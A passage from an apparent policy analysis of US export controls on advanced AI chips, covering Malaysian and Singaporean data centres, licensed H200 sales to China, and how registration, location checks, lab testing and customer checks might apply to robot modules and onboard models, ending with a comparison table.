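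The economic objection is mostly about the November rule. Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021, and analysts quoted in CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) warn that closer scrutiny could slow growth. Defenders can point to the exclusions for US-based companies and recommender systems, and to the size of the limit for remote users, but the exclusions do little for a Malaysian cloud company that has no Chinese customers and needs a licence for every purchase of advanced chips. *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’* (Ang, 2026) reports that Singapore's government does not condone companies using their association with the country to get round foreign laws.

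Exporters also complain that they cannot investigate everyone who might eventually use a chip. *Mind the Gap* (Powers, 2026) links the growing burden to a Commerce Department that stresses enforcement while talking less with industry. The complaint is fair for a small reseller but less persuasive for a chip maker whose customer spends billions, because the maker can demand the names of affiliates and large users as a condition of sale.

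Huang argued at the hearing that older American chips should be allowed to compete abroad where the government permits it. Senator Katie Britt called that position "totally unacceptable". Licensed sales do give export-control agencies more information. An H200 that reaches China with a licence comes with a laboratory certificate, a named buyer and a list of remote users, none of which come with a smuggled chip. But having this information does not make the chip less useful to the Chinese military, so it is not enough to decide whether BIS should approve the sale.

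### Which tools would work for machines

Registering and tracking each chip would add a larger percentage to the price of robot chips than to that of data-centre chips, because robot chips are cheaper. An H200 data-centre chip costs very roughly $30,000, a Jetson Thor module for robots about $3,000 in bulk and an Orin Nano Super kit about $250. If registering and tracking one chip cost $50, that would add 0.2 percent to the price of the H200, 1.7 percent to the Thor module and 20 percent to the Orin kit.

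An inspector can reach 10,000 data-centre chips at one address, but seeing 10,000 robots would take a thousand visits if each warehouse has ten. Data-centre operators also tend to keep databases of which device is in which rack. A robot maker probably knows the serial number of each module it installs, but the warehouse that bought the robot may never have seen those numbers.

Signal delay works badly for locating robots because of how they connect. A mobile network can easily add 30 milliseconds, which corresponds to 3,000 kilometres. With that delay, the landmark's operator could not tell whether a robot in Singapore was actually in Shenzhen. A warehouse robot on a fast fixed network would be easier to locate until someone moved it. A drone that runs its own model may not connect at all.

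Laboratory testing would transfer more easily. Modules of one type are nearly identical, so a laboratory could test a few from each batch to check that they match the data sheet. A register of serial numbers would also be practical for the most powerful modules, especially if both the module maker and the robot maker reported them, and it would make modules found in wreckage quicker to trace. Asking owners to return modules might work for large commercial fleets, but the owners would need spares because a robot can't run without its processor.

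Customer checks could apply to anyone who buys modules in bulk. If BIS required them for purchases of more than 500 Thor modules a year, it would learn about robot manufacturers and large distributors, but not about the hundreds of small companies that each made one delivery to Russia. A licence requirement like the one for the five high-risk countries would cover small orders too, but BIS would then receive very many applications from farms and universities.

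None of these tools would reveal much about an onboard model. A register of chips does not show which weights they hold, and nobody can recall a file once its owner has copied it. Billing records might show that a robot maker had rented a cluster, but training a model for a small drone can take so little computing that it would not stand out. Cloud controls can help with robots that depend on remote models, because the provider has an account for whoever operates the robots, but running a model onboard creates no such record.

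The table covers information that US agencies can obtain under the rules in force in December 2026, leaving out the proposals.

| Question | Data-centre chips | Onboard chips | Onboard models |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is inside? | Type and quantity on a licence application; for H200-class sales to China, a laboratory test of a sample | Usually only a description of the whole machine; the exact chip if BIS asks the exporter | Nothing on the export record; a description if BIS asks, which it can test only with the weights |
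| Who made it? | The chip maker, and often the designer through foundry reports | The designer through foundry reports for some advanced chips; otherwise the module maker's name from the exporter | The developer's name if the exporter knows it; ancestry only through technical tests |
| Where is it? | The licensed buyer and destination; afterwards inspections, tips and whatever a chip maker's voluntary tracking turns up | The machine's destination on the day of export, with few inspections afterwards | Wherever the machine is, plus any number of copies elsewhere |
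| What does it run now? | Planned remote users for licensed sales to China; large Chinese users elsewhere if the data centre applies for a licence; rarely the actual work | Unknown unless someone examines the machine or its maker's logs | Unknown after the first update or change by the owner |
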